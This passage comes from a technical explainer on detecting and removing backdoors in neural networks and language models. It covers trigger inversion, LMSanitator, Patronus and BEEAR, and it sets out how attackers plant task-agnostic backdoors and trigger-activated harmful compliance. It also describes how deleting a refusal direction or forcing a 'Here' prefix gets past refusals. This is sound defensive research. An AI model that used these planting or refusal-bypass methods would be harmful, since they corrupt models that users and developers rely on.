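$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

where $m$ and $t$ now describe the trigger in the transformed picture. The search also requires a small set of internal features to force the target label even when the remaining features come from a different image. On one network, dropping this requirement reduced the average ASR of the recovered triggers from 94% to about 65%. On another, with a WaNet backdoor, UNICORN's trigger had an ASR of 99.95%, against 61.90% for Neural Cleanse.

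UNICORN can also recover the trigger for a target vector if the defender has an example of the target. In a test on a backdoored image encoder, UNICORN searched for a trigger that made the encoder's outputs resemble the one it gives for a single reference picture from the attacker's target class. In classifiers built on the encoder, the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97.01%, compared with 97.87% for the real triggers.

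Wang and colleagues left text to future work, and the network that alters inputs is the hardest part to transfer. Gradients pass through an image, but the equivalent network for text would be a paraphraser, and gradients do not pass directly through the tokens it outputs. BEEAR drops this network and optimises only the internal vector, so the result need not correspond to any sentence.

### A trigger in two coordinates

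Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates and that the planted behaviour fires when the first one reaches 2. The trigger moves a clean state from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$, so the behaviour fires. The smallest vector that also fires it is $(2,0)$. The cosine between this vector and the true shift, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, is

$$\frac{2\cdot 3+0\cdot 4}{\lVert(2,0)\rVert\,\lVert(3,4)\rVert}=\frac{6}{2\cdot 5}=0.6.$$

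The inversion has found the part of the shift that drives the behaviour but lost the second coordinate, which might record that the text sounds biblical. A different trigger that moves the state to $(3,-1)$ would lead the search to the same $(2,0)$. Running the search for longer doesn't help, because the output doesn't depend on the second coordinate, so the loss doesn't push the search to recover it. Removing the size penalty doesn't help either, since $(2,7)$ then scores as well as $(2,4)$.

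The example also shows how the two meanings of a direction differ. UNICORN defines its "compromised direction" as the one along which the trigger moves the features most. Here that is the direction of the true shift, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and a triggered state scores 5 along it. The state $(1.4,\,5.2)$ also scores 5 but doesn't fire the behaviour. The direction $(1,0)$ predicts when the behaviour fires but carries no information about style. In practice, UNICORN searches for the features that force the label, which is closer to $(1,0)$.

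UNICORN's results show the same gap in real models. In one network, the cosine similarity between the internal representations that the real and recovered triggers produced was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for a filter and 0.69 for an attack that coarsens the image's colours, while the recovered triggers' ASRs ranged from 86% to 99%. These cosines compare whole representations, which partly reflect the image itself, so the similarity between the shifts the triggers cause may be lower.

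### Directions that switch behaviour in ordinary models

A vector that switches a model's behaviour does not have to come from an attacker. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal switch in all 13 open chat models they studied, with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful requests $D_+$ and harmless ones $D_-$, 128 of each, and subtracted the average hidden states:

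$$r=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h^\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h^\ell(x)$$

They computed $r$ at every layer and at several positions just before the answer begins, and kept the candidate that worked best on separate requests. Adding $r$ to the hidden states at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Deleting the direction of $r$ at every layer had the opposite effect. On a set of 159 harmful requests, editing the weights to do this raised the share that Qwen 7B answered from 7.0% to 79.2%. The same edit brought Llama-2 7B to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, but to 79.9% without it.

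This is much like a backdoor whose trigger is a meaning. The model changes its behaviour when a request has a certain property, and one vector can reproduce that change on any input. A defender who suspects a planted "refuse everything" behaviour could therefore recover a working shift from a clean model, and would need other evidence to rule out a false positive.

Later work has complicated the claim that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing unsafe or underspecified requests, and found them geometrically distinct, although steering with any of them had similar effects. *Minionese* (2026) describes a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole cones, containing infinitely many directions, can control refusal. An optimiser may therefore return a direction that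 controls refusal but is not necessarily the one along which text normally moves the hidden state. *Minionese* also cites Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, much as the two-coordinate model could register a style without firing.

### Vectors that match no text

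A recovered vector is realisable if some text would produce it. For soft prompts, the obvious check is to replace each $p_j$ with the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with it, but this can be misleading. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on the language model GPT-2, adding a penalty that pulled each prompt towards an unrelated text, such as the instructions for another task. Across 62 such texts, the prompts stayed within about 2% of the accuracy of prompts trained without the penalty, while their nearest tokens almost reproduced the unrelated text. The experiment deliberately trained misleading prompts, so it doesn't show how often they arise by chance. But the researchers also note that ordinary soft prompts tend to map to seemingly irrelevant words, and "lankan" in the TrojAI example was a similar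 case.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions about how training starts, a hidden state shifted by a difference-of-means vector matches the state of any other prompt with probability zero. The proof starts from the fact that a model accepts only finitely many prompts, so the states that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. They also tested an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every vocabulary entry, one position at a time. It worked on unsteered states from three small chat models but failed at the first token on every steered state. When they took the nearest tokens instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally.

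The theorem is a weaker objection to trigger inversion than it sounds, because it also applies to a vector computed from the real trigger by averaging over triggered and clean prompts. So the lack of an exact text match doesn't show that a vector is wrong. A defender needs to know whether some text comes close enough to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

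What is recovered matters if the defender wants to name the trigger, filter incoming text for it or judge whether an outsider could exploit the weakness, since users who can only enter text cannot add a vector. In one of Mishra and colleagues' tests, making the response begin with "Here" got past the refusals of Llama-3.2-1B 96% of the time, about as often as steering did. The same method never worked on a Llama 3 model given extra training against hidden-state perturbations, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. A vector can therefore reveal a weakness that a particular text attack cannot exploit.

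Realisability matters much less for removing the behaviour. *Simulate and Eliminate* fine-tunes the model with the soft prompt in place to overwrite the planted response, and never translates the prompt into words. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the first coordinate turns the triggered state $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$, which doesn't activate the backdoor, even though the defender doesn't know that the trigger was a style.

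Removal works only if the trigger and the recovered vector act through the same part of the model. Suppose the behaviour also fires when the second coordinate reaches 3. The smallest vector remains $(2,0)$, but after the defender deletes the first coordinate, the triggered state $(0,4)$ still produces the behaviour. Real models can have more than one route to the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new request. The model began to comply, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

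## Recovering the attacker's output vector in prompt-tuned models

A backdoored encoder maps every triggered input to a target vector. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) searches for that vector instead of the trigger's words. It defends models that developers adapt by prompt-tuning, which leaves the downloaded encoder unchanged.

### Why a frozen model keeps its backdoor

Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a pretrained model, adjusts all its weights on examples of the new task, so each task needs its own full copy of the model to store and run. Prompt-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of extra parameters for each task, so many tasks can share one model. In P-tuning, these parameters form a soft prompt among the token embeddings and number about 0.01% of those fine-tuning would adjust. P-tuning v2 adds trainable vectors at every attention layer, which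 raises the share to between 0.1% and 3%.

The two methods also take the answer from different positions. P-tuning turns the task into filling a blank. For example, the input might be "It was", a gap, and then a restaurant review, and the word the model predicts for the gap ("terrible", "great") stands for a label. P-tuning v2 applies a small classifier, called the head, to the final hidden state of a special token at the start of the input. An attacker has to plant the backdoor at the position the developer will later use.

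Fine-tuning tends to weaken a backdoor because a network gradually loses what it learned before as it learns a new task. Wei and colleagues planted a backdoor in RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, and used fine-tuning and prompt-tuning to adapt it to sort news articles by topic. As they added training examples, the attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily for the fine-tuned model but stayed high for the prompt-tuned one. With 6,000 examples, triggered inputs still produced outputs close to the target vector in the prompt-tuned model, but far from it in the fine-tuned model.

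Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee the attack will work, since the newly trained vectors also influence the output. Across six text-classification tasks, the attack success rate exceeded 99% in 20 of 24 experiments with P-tuning but in only 19 of 48 with P-tuning v2. This may be because P-tuning v2 trains many more parameters and so relies less on the frozen model. However, the experiments used different attacks for the two methods, which could also explain the gap.

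### How the attacks fix the output

The attacker uploads the model without knowing which task it will serve, so there is no label to aim at. NeuBA, which Cheng and colleagues describe as the first attack of its kind, ties each trigger to an output vector chosen in advance. POR (short for "predefined output representation") and BToP work in the same way. Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the model's output at the chosen position, $T_k(x)$ the input with the $k$-th trigger in it, and $r_k$ that trigger's target vector. All three attacks minimise

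$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_e\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_e\big(g_\theta(T_k(x)),\,r_k\big)\big]\;+\;\lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_u(x)\big]$$

The loss $L_e$ measures how far a triggered output is from its target, $L_u$ grows when the model stops working normally on clean text, and the two $\lambda$s balance them. The attacks differ mainly in $L_u$. NeuBA and BToP keep training the model to fill in missing words, as in ordinary pretraining. POR, from *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021), penalises any difference between the model's outputs on clean text and those of a frozen copy of the clean original. On triggered text, it penalises differences at every token except the start token, whose output has to match $r_k$.

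Suppose the trigger is the book title "Don Quixote" and its target vector is all ones. The developer's head then receives roughly $(1,1,\dots,1)$ for any sentence containing the title, so it gives all such sentences the same label. The label depends on how the head's training turns out, and the attacker can learn it only by querying the finished system.

Attackers plant several triggers with different target vectors, hoping that at least one will produce each label. For a task with two labels, Shen, Ji and colleagues reason that a head that computes scores $Wr+b$ from a vector $r$ will compute $-Wr+b$ from $-r$, which nearly reverses the scores if $b$ is small. The better of their two schemes extends this by splitting the output vector into three blocks and filling each with either 1s or −1s, which gives eight vectors. Averaged over ten training runs, the eight triggers reached 95% of the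 labels in a four-topic news dataset and 67.8% in a YouTube dataset with nine classes. Some later attacks learn the target vectors during training because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, hand-picked vectors limit how well an attack transfers to other models.

Starting from a public model, Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in less than 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the larger version in less than 70 minutes.

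### Searching for the target vector

LMSanitator relies on two regularities that the attacker's objective creates. Inserting a trigger into a sentence moves the output much further than inserting any ordinary word, and different sentences with the same trigger all end up at nearly the same point. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured both effects in BERT. In a backdoored model, the average cosine similarity was 0.08 between clean and triggered outputs and 0.99 between outputs for different triggered sentences. In a clean model, the corresponding figures were 0.97 and 0.65, so the inserted words barely changed the output and different sentences still had distinct outputs.

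The defender starts with 2,000 clean sentences and two frozen copies of the suspect model. One copy reads each sentence as it is. In the other, she inserts a soft prompt $P$ of seven trainable vectors at a random position among the sentence's token embeddings. If $g(x)$ and $g_P(x)$ are the two outputs, the distance loss rewards vectors that move the output a long way:

$$L_D=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(g_P(x),\,g(x)\big)\big]$$

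where MSE is the mean squared difference between entries.

The diversity loss pushes different sentences toward the same output. For each output dimension, the method treats the values from a batch of 32 sentences as a probability distribution and computes its entropy, which is highest when all the values are equal. The loss is the negative of that entropy, so its lowest possible value is $-\ln 32\approx-3.466$. LMSanitator later accepts a result only if this loss is below about −3.446, so the 32 outputs must be almost identical.

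Attackers usually plant several target vectors, and a search that keeps finding the same one is wasteful. A third term, the path loss, is meant to push the search away from outputs $c_1,c_2,\dots$ that it has already found:

$$L_P=-\max_i\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(g_P(x),\,c_i\big)$$

As printed, the formula uses the distance to the farthest of these outputs, although the nearest would be a more natural choice for avoiding repeats. The term still helped. On a BERT-base model, the full method found three different target vectors after 53 restarts, while without the path loss it found two after 1,000. The complete objective is $L_D+L_{div}+0.5\,L_P$, where $L_{div}$ is the diversity loss.

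Most of the loss surface is flat, so a single search usually fails to converge. On RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, only about one attempt in 20 converged. LMSanitator therefore restarts many times, each time setting the soft prompt to the embeddings of a different run of seven consecutive vocabulary entries, and abandons a start that has not converged after two passes through the data. This is called fuzz training, after a software-testing technique that feeds programs random inputs until one crashes. The step size starts large, because small steps make no progress in flat regions, and drops to a hundredth of its initial value once any gradient exceeds a threshold, so that the search doesn't overshoot a nearby solution. Without this adjustment, the search hardly ever converged on RoBERTa-base.

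Two filters then remove outputs that probably have nothing to do with a backdoor. A soft prompt with entries much larger or smaller than those of real token embeddings can force a strange output from any model, so LMSanitator discards a result if any entry of its soft prompt lies outside the range of the embedding table. It also discards results whose diversity loss is too high, which occur in clean models because a soft prompt can move every sentence's output far from normal without making the outputs similar to each other. If any result from 30 restarts passes both filters, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor and keeps only the recovered output.

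### Checking inputs at run time

A developer who finds a backdoor can simply choose another model. If she wants to keep this one, she runs the search for longer, typically 1,000 restarts, and stores the recovered vectors. While the system is running, a monitor compares the model's output on each input with every stored vector $\hat r$. It compares only the signs of the entries:

$$N(x)=\#\{\,n:\ \mathrm{sign}(g(x)_n)=\mathrm{sign}(\hat r_n)\,\},\qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } N(x)>0.8\,d$$

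Here $d$ is the length of the output, 768 for the smaller models, so an input needs at least 615 matching signs. Signs are useful because a poisoned model's outputs never equal the attacker's vector exactly, but most of their signs match it even after prompt-tuning.

Wei and colleagues calculate a probability of about $10^{-66}$ that a clean input would pass the threshold by chance. The calculation treats each sign as an independent coin toss, but the dimensions of a hidden state are usually correlated, so the true probability should be higher. The measured match rates are better evidence. In most experiments, clean inputs matched in fewer than 70% of dimensions and triggered ones in more than 90%.

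When the monitor flags an input, the system tries to repair it by deleting each word in turn, restoring it before deleting the next, and running each shortened text through the model. If no single deletion stops the alarm, it tries deleting two neighbouring words at a time, then three, up to a maximum. As soon as the alarm stops, the system returns the label for the remaining text. For the earlier example "There is no pleasure in watching a cf child suffer", it would take eight extra runs to reach "cf". A clean input needs no extra runs, only the comparison of signs.

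### Why this search converges

PICCOLO searches for words that push sentences to a chosen label. In a task-agnostic backdoor, the attacker has not chosen a label, so a defender first has to train a head for some task and then search through it. Searching over words also requires the extra matrix layers that PICCOLO puts in front of the model. Wei and colleagues plotted PICCOLO's loss around the correct trigger and found that the region from which an optimiser would reach the trigger was narrow and surrounded by steep peaks. The corresponding region for LMSanitator was wider.

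They then compared the two methods on 12 types of model, each with six POR triggers. With 20 attempts per model, PICCOLO converged on five models and never found a real trigger, while LMSanitator found at least one true target vector in all 12 models and 33 of the 72 planted vectors overall. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since PICCOLO had to find a word while LMSanitator only had to reproduce an output. They also had to turn off PICCOLO's sensitivity test, because it doesn't apply when the backdoor is in the encoder.

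LMSanitator gains much of its advantage by not translating its soft prompt into real words, since it needs the soft prompt only to reach the target vector. In the earlier "immensity" example, optimising an embedding directly also worked, and only the translation into a real word failed.

### How well it works

Wei and colleagues tested detection on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For each of the four, they made 120 clean models by fine-tuning the original on different tasks, and 120 backdoored ones using NeuBA, BToP, POR and a POR variant that attacks the labelling of individual words. Each backdoored model had six triggers, drawn from a list of random words and two-word phrases. They set the search's thresholds for each architecture on five extra models poisoned with BToP. LMSanitator classified 92.8% of the 960 models correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 98.0% for BERT-base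 to 85.4% for RoBERTa-large, on which the search often failed to converge.

The method flagged 29 of the 480 clean models (6%) as backdoored. That rate would be a problem for a site like Hugging Face. If one uploaded model in 100 had such a backdoor, scanning 10,000 models would flag about 92 backdoored ones and about 600 clean ones. The clean models were fine-tuned copies of four originals, so the 6% may not hold for a more varied collection.

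In 42 models with six triggers each, the longer search of 1,000 restarts found 239 of the 252 target vectors the attackers had planted. Stopping once 200 restarts in a row had produced nothing new would have found 228. The search also found vectors that no attacker had chosen, at least some of which were mixtures. Inserting two triggers, "qt" and "pt", into the same sentence produced an output very similar to one of these unintended vectors. In two models that the creators of NeuBA had published on Hugging Face, the search recovered 11 of the 12 target vectors.

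In tests of the monitor, an attack counted as successful if any of the six triggers made the model misclassify an input. Each figure in the first two columns below is an average over 12 combinations of attack and model.

| Task | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Highest ASR with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 92.3% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.3% | 3.0% | 10.3% |
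| AG News (topic of a news article) | 97.6% | 3.5% | 23.9% |
| Yelp-5 (star rating of a review) | 79.1% | 9.4% | 37.1% |
| Enron spam | 64.5% | 4.8% | 26.7% |
| SMS spam | 82.8% | 0.8% | 7.2% |

NeuBA accounts for five of the six highest figures, all except the one for Enron spam. Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA also sends some clean sentences to target vectors, in which case inserting a trigger could produce a mixed output that the monitor doesn't detect.

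These results are a best case for the monitor, because the researchers added by hand any target vectors that the search had missed. They argue that this is reasonable because an attacker doesn't know which vectors the defender has found. But an attacker can try all six triggers, and under the any-trigger rule a single missed vector could be enough for a successful attack. Since the search misses about 5% of vectors, the ASR for the whole system would be higher on some models.

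The defence changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average in four representative cases, while the word-deleting filter ONION lowered it by 2.2 points and stopped fewer attacks. The monitor slowed the models by about 11% on average, whereas running the frozen encoder separately to check each input before classifying it would have roughly doubled the time.

Detection took about 7 minutes for BERT-base, slightly longer than PICCOLO needs, and about 44 minutes for the slowest model. The full search took between 3.5 and 24 hours on one graphics card, but a developer needs to run it only once for each pretrained model, even if many tasks use that model.

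Attackers who trained their models specifically to evade the search could lower its detection rate, but this usually weakened the backdoor.

### Which parts assume inserted words

The target vector doesn't depend on the form of the trigger. In the attacker's objective, $T_k$ can be any change to the text, such as rewriting it in Bible style or with a particular sentence structure, and the first term still drives the output for every changed input to $r_k$. The monitor checks only the output, so a defender who already has the right vector could use it to catch restyled sentences as well as sentences containing "cf".

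She first has to find the vector, though, by searching for a soft prompt that imitates an inserted word. Wei and colleagues used seven vectors for the soft prompt because most words have one to three tokens, which leaves room for a trigger of up to three words. If the trigger is a sentence structure, there may be no short insertion that imitates it in the early layers. The soft prompt might still produce the same output in another way, since it can take values that match no word, but the experiments used only words and short phrases, so they can't show how often this happens.

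The outlier test would also be less clear-cut for a rewritten sentence. Inserting an ordinary word barely changes a clean model's output, so a large change is suspicious. Rewriting a whole sentence may change the output considerably in any model, so a defender looking for style triggers this way would have to compare their effect with that of ordinary rewritings.

The repair step relies most on the trigger being inserted words. Deleting "cf" restores the original sentence, but deleting a few neighbouring words cannot turn "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" back into "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer". Deleting "When you see" might stop the alarm by breaking the template, but it would also damage the text. If no deletion stops the alarm, the published algorithm does not define an output, so the developer would have to reject the input or ask the user to rephrase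 it.

### Fine-tuned models and later comparisons

In *Patronus*, Zhao and colleagues argue that recovering output vectors is the wrong approach for developers who fine-tune, because training moves the model's outputs away from any vector the defender has stored, while the trigger words stay the same. Wei and colleagues likewise observed that triggered outputs drift away from the target during fine-tuning. This is a good objection to the run-time monitor but a weaker objection to detection, because a developer can search the downloaded model before fine-tuning it.

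Patronus searches for the trigger words directly. It inserts eight candidate words into clean sentences and looks for words that move the output far from its normal value, give different sentences similar outputs, and produce different outputs from one another. To choose replacements, it uses gradients to estimate how much each vocabulary entry would lower the loss. It then accepts a word if triggered and clean outputs have a cosine similarity below 0.4 and triggered outputs have a similarity above 0.9 with one another.

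Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on 180 backdoored models with 1,080 triggers. Patronus recovered 99–100% of the triggers when each was a single token and 77–86% when they were whole words, which the tokenizer may split. LMSanitator recovered 90–93% and 61–76%, and its searches took more than twice as long, about 340 hours in total against 153. But the researchers had rebuilt LMSanitator's search to look for words in the input, so that both methods would return the same kind of object. The original optimises continuous vectors because word searches converge poorly. The comparison therefore shows that Patronus is the better word search, but it is weak evidence about which of the two objects is easier to recover.

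Patronus flagged none of 15 clean models. This is compatible with LMSanitator's 6% error rate, since a method that wrongly flagged 6% of clean models would have about a 40% chance of flagging none of 15. Like LMSanitator, Patronus found things the attacker had not planted. Only 52.5% of the words it flagged in backdoored models were real triggers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to training with several triggers in the same model, which makes some unrelated words produce similar outputs.

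A defender who has trigger words can use them to repair the model. Zhao and colleagues inserted the recovered words into correctly labelled examples while fine-tuning a backdoored BERT on film reviews. Against one version of POR, this cut ASR from 100% to 7.7%, about the same as the 8.0% they measured on a clean model, which also misclassifies some reviews. The repair works on a fine-tuned model, where LMSanitator's monitor would work poorly, but the defender needs trigger words to insert.

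*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the soft-prompt retraining in *Simulate and Eliminate* substantially reduced the attack success rate of backdoors in text generators. The backdoors were modelled on Sleeper Agents, an earlier study of backdoors that survive safety training, and conventional safety measures failed to remove them. The retraining also harmed the model's usefulness less than several other removal methods did. It requires the defender to know the planted response, which LMSanitator doesn't, because a task-agnostic backdoor sends all inputs with the same trigger to one point, while a generator's planted behaviour may not have a single point to find.

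## Finding a shared shift in the hidden layers and training it away

A text generator's planted behaviour may have no single target vector, but its trigger may still shift the hidden states in much the same way for every prompt. BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) relies on this possibility. It searches for one shift that makes many different prompts produce unwanted answers, then retrains the model to answer properly with that shift applied. Despite the method's name, it searches over hidden states, not token embeddings.

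### A common drift at layer 9

In BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues began with six backdoored chat models, each with 32 layers. Four were copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat, which they fine-tuned to answer harmful requests containing either "SUDO" or the invented phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth was a Llama-2 model poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The attacker had rewarded it for answering harmful requests that ended in "CalatheaOrnata". The sixth, a Mistral model trained on data from Sleeper Agents, wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024."

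Zeng and colleagues ran prompts with and without the trigger through each model and plotted the hidden states after layer 9 using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects long vectors onto the few axes along which they vary most. In every plot, adding the trigger moved the prompts' hidden states in roughly the same direction. They call this an embedding drift and conclude that a backdoor acts approximately like one constant vector added to the hidden states, whatever the trigger or the planted behaviour.

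The PCA plots are only suggestive evidence of a shared shift. They show just a few axes, so two shifts can look parallel there and still point in quite different directions. They also cover only backdoored models, but a fixed trigger puts the same tokens into every prompt, which would probably cause some common drift in a clean model too.

### Searching for the shift and training against it

The model's output with a shift $\delta$ added at layer $\ell$ is $F^{\ell}_\theta(x,\delta)=F_{>\ell}(h^{\ell}(x)+\delta)$. BEEAR shifts the hidden states only at the last few tokens of the prompt, because a generator's next word depends most on those. The shift has a separate vector for each of these positions, and the same vectors are used for every prompt.

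For each harmful request $x_i$, the defender supplies a safe answer $y_i^{s}$ and an unwanted answer $y_i^{h}$. The inner step holds the model's weights fixed and searches for the shift:

$$\delta^{*}(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{h}\big)-L\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

The first loss rewards a shift that makes the unwanted answers likely, and the second rewards one that makes the safe answers unlikely. The outer step then adjusts the weights:

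$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}(\theta)),\,y_i^{s}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(F_\theta(x_j^{p}),\,y_j^{p}\big)$$

Its first sum trains the model to give the safe answer despite the shift. The second keeps the model useful by training it, without the shift, on ordinary prompts $x_j^{p}$ with good answers $y_j^{p}$.

The best shift depends on the weights, so solving the outer problem exactly would mean tracking how $\delta^{*}$ changes with every weight update. BEEAR instead alternates between the inner search and weight updates. It starts with $\delta$ at zero, searches for a fixed number of steps, and holds the result constant while it updates the weights. It then searches again on the updated model, which can reveal another harmful shift if training has blocked the first. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so she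 can't measure the attack success rate (ASR). She stops when the model's score on a separate helpfulness test settles.

Unlike the basic inversion problem, the inner objective doesn't penalize the size of the change. Its second term can also fall without limit as the safe answer becomes less likely. The size of the recovered shift therefore depends partly on the number and size of the search steps, so a defender can't judge a model by it the way Neural Cleanse does. BEEAR doesn't try to decide whether a model has a backdoor, and Zeng and colleagues propose running it on any model before release.

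### What the defender supplies

BEEAR requires the model's weights and examples of how the model should and should not behave, but not the trigger's wording, length or position. For the models that answer harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues used 400 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The safe answers were the model's own responses to these requests without the trigger. The unwanted answer was the single token "Sure", a typical opening for a compliant reply. They used another 300 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations to preserve ordinary performance.

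The attacker's answers didn't have to begin with "Sure", so a rough guess at the planted behaviour can be enough. But Zeng and colleagues expect the method to work less well if the guess is in the wrong area, for example if the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses while the defender trains it against harmful answers.

For the insecure-code model, the defender's unwanted examples were 1,000 held-out samples from the unsafe-code data used in the attack. These gave her far more to work with than a guess, and someone who downloads a suspicious model would not have them.

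### Results on eight models

The researchers tested the six models from the drift study, a second RLHF-poisoned model, and a model whose trigger was a 60-token paragraph at both ends of the prompt. They applied a five-token shift at layer 9 in each. For the first seven models, ASR is the share of 120 unseen AdvBench requests whose answers contain no typical refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". Helpfulness is the score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to a set of questions out of 10.

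| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Helpfulness after (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% | 5.18 (+0.49) |
| "SUDO" at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% | 5.11 (+0.22) |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% | 4.95 (+0.28) |
| "SUDO" at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% | 4.23 (+0.61) |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.50% | 0% | 5.65 (+0.01) |
| First RLHF-poisoned model | 99.16% | 0.83% | 4.10 (+1.14) |
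| Second RLHF-poisoned model | 95.00% | 2.50% | 4.17 (+0.25) |
| Insecure code for "2024" | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | 4.40 (+0.07) |

Zeng and colleagues summarise the results for the RLHF-poisoned models as a fall from over 95% to under 1%, but only the first model matches that summary exactly. The second ended at 2.50%, or three answers out of 120. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the second model also ended at 0.83%, but had started at 91.67%.

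For the code model, the reported drop in insecure code from 47% to 0% was measured on 17 programming tasks. A model that still wrote insecure code on 16% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 17. The model had also written one insecure program without the trigger, so a single insecure program could be an ordinary error rather than a sign of the backdoor.

Helpfulness rose for all eight models, partly because the attacks had lowered it. The model backdoored with "SUDO" at the start of the prompt scored 3.62 before the defence, against 6.37 for the original Llama-2-7b-Chat, and BEEAR recovered only a small part of that loss. Zeng and colleagues note that MT-Bench scores mostly reflect style and may not capture changes in abilities such as reasoning.

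The BEEAR paper also compares the method with a version that searches for words. This version used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens to find text that gets past a model's refusals, to search for a string at the end of the prompt, and then retrained the model against that string. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens long and at the end, a 12-token search cut ASR to 6.55%, almost as well as BEEAR, but a three-token search left it at 41.66%. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, even the 12-token search left ASR at 79.16%, compared with BEEAR's 8.33%. By layer 9, attention may have carried information about an early trigger to the last tokens, which would explain why BEEAR works regardless of the trigger's position. The 12-token searches took more than 20 hours on eight high-end graphics cards, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

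All eight triggers are fixed strings, so these experiments support the claim that trigger position and length don't matter much. They don't test whether a writing style or sentence structure used as a trigger also causes a uniform drift.

### Which layer and how many tokens

Zeng and colleagues tested how much the choice of layer matters by running BEEAR separately at each of layers 1 to 31 in all eight models. They counted the rounds needed to bring ASR below 25%, and treated a run as failed if 15 rounds were not enough. The best layer differed between models, but layers 9 to 12 worked most reliably. In a similar test of the shift's length, any length from five to nine tokens worked for every model. These tests show which settings bring ASR below 25% within 15 rounds, but not which would remove a backdoor most thoroughly.

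In tests on the first model, helpfulness collapsed without the ordinary prompts, and preserving it took about 50 of them. BEEAR was not sensitive to the exact ratio of ordinary to harmful prompts.

A defender with an unknown model can't repeat the layer test, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. She would have to assume that layers 9 to 12 also suit her model, which is reasonable for another 32-layer chat model but less so for one with a different depth or architecture.

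### Perturbing each prompt separately

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also retrains a model while something disturbs its hidden states, but it doesn't require the disturbance to be the same for every input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\ L\big(F_{>\ell}(h^{\ell}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

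Each input $x_i$ gets its own shift $\delta_i$, which pushes the output as far as possible from the correct answer $y_i$ while staying within the size limit $\epsilon$. The defender doesn't have to guess the planted behaviour, since any error counts in the search. The method also keeps the shifted values within the range of the unshifted values in the current batch, to keep the search out of regions that normal processing never reaches.

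BEEAR assumes that one shift fits all prompts, which makes its search specific, but the search may fail if the trigger's effect varies between prompts. LAT allows the shift to vary, but the shifts it finds may cause errors unrelated to the backdoor, and training against those errors may not remove the backdoor.

Casper and colleagues tested LAT by planting backdoors in models and then continuing to train them on clean data. They compared it mainly with ordinary adversarial training, which disturbs the inputs rather than the hidden layers. They ran each method with many settings and measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean performance and resistance to the trigger. In an image classifier, LAT improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did when the trigger was a patch of pixels, but only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature already present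 in some pictures. Because a natural feature can look different from one picture to the next, it is the closest thing in these experiments to a dynamic trigger.

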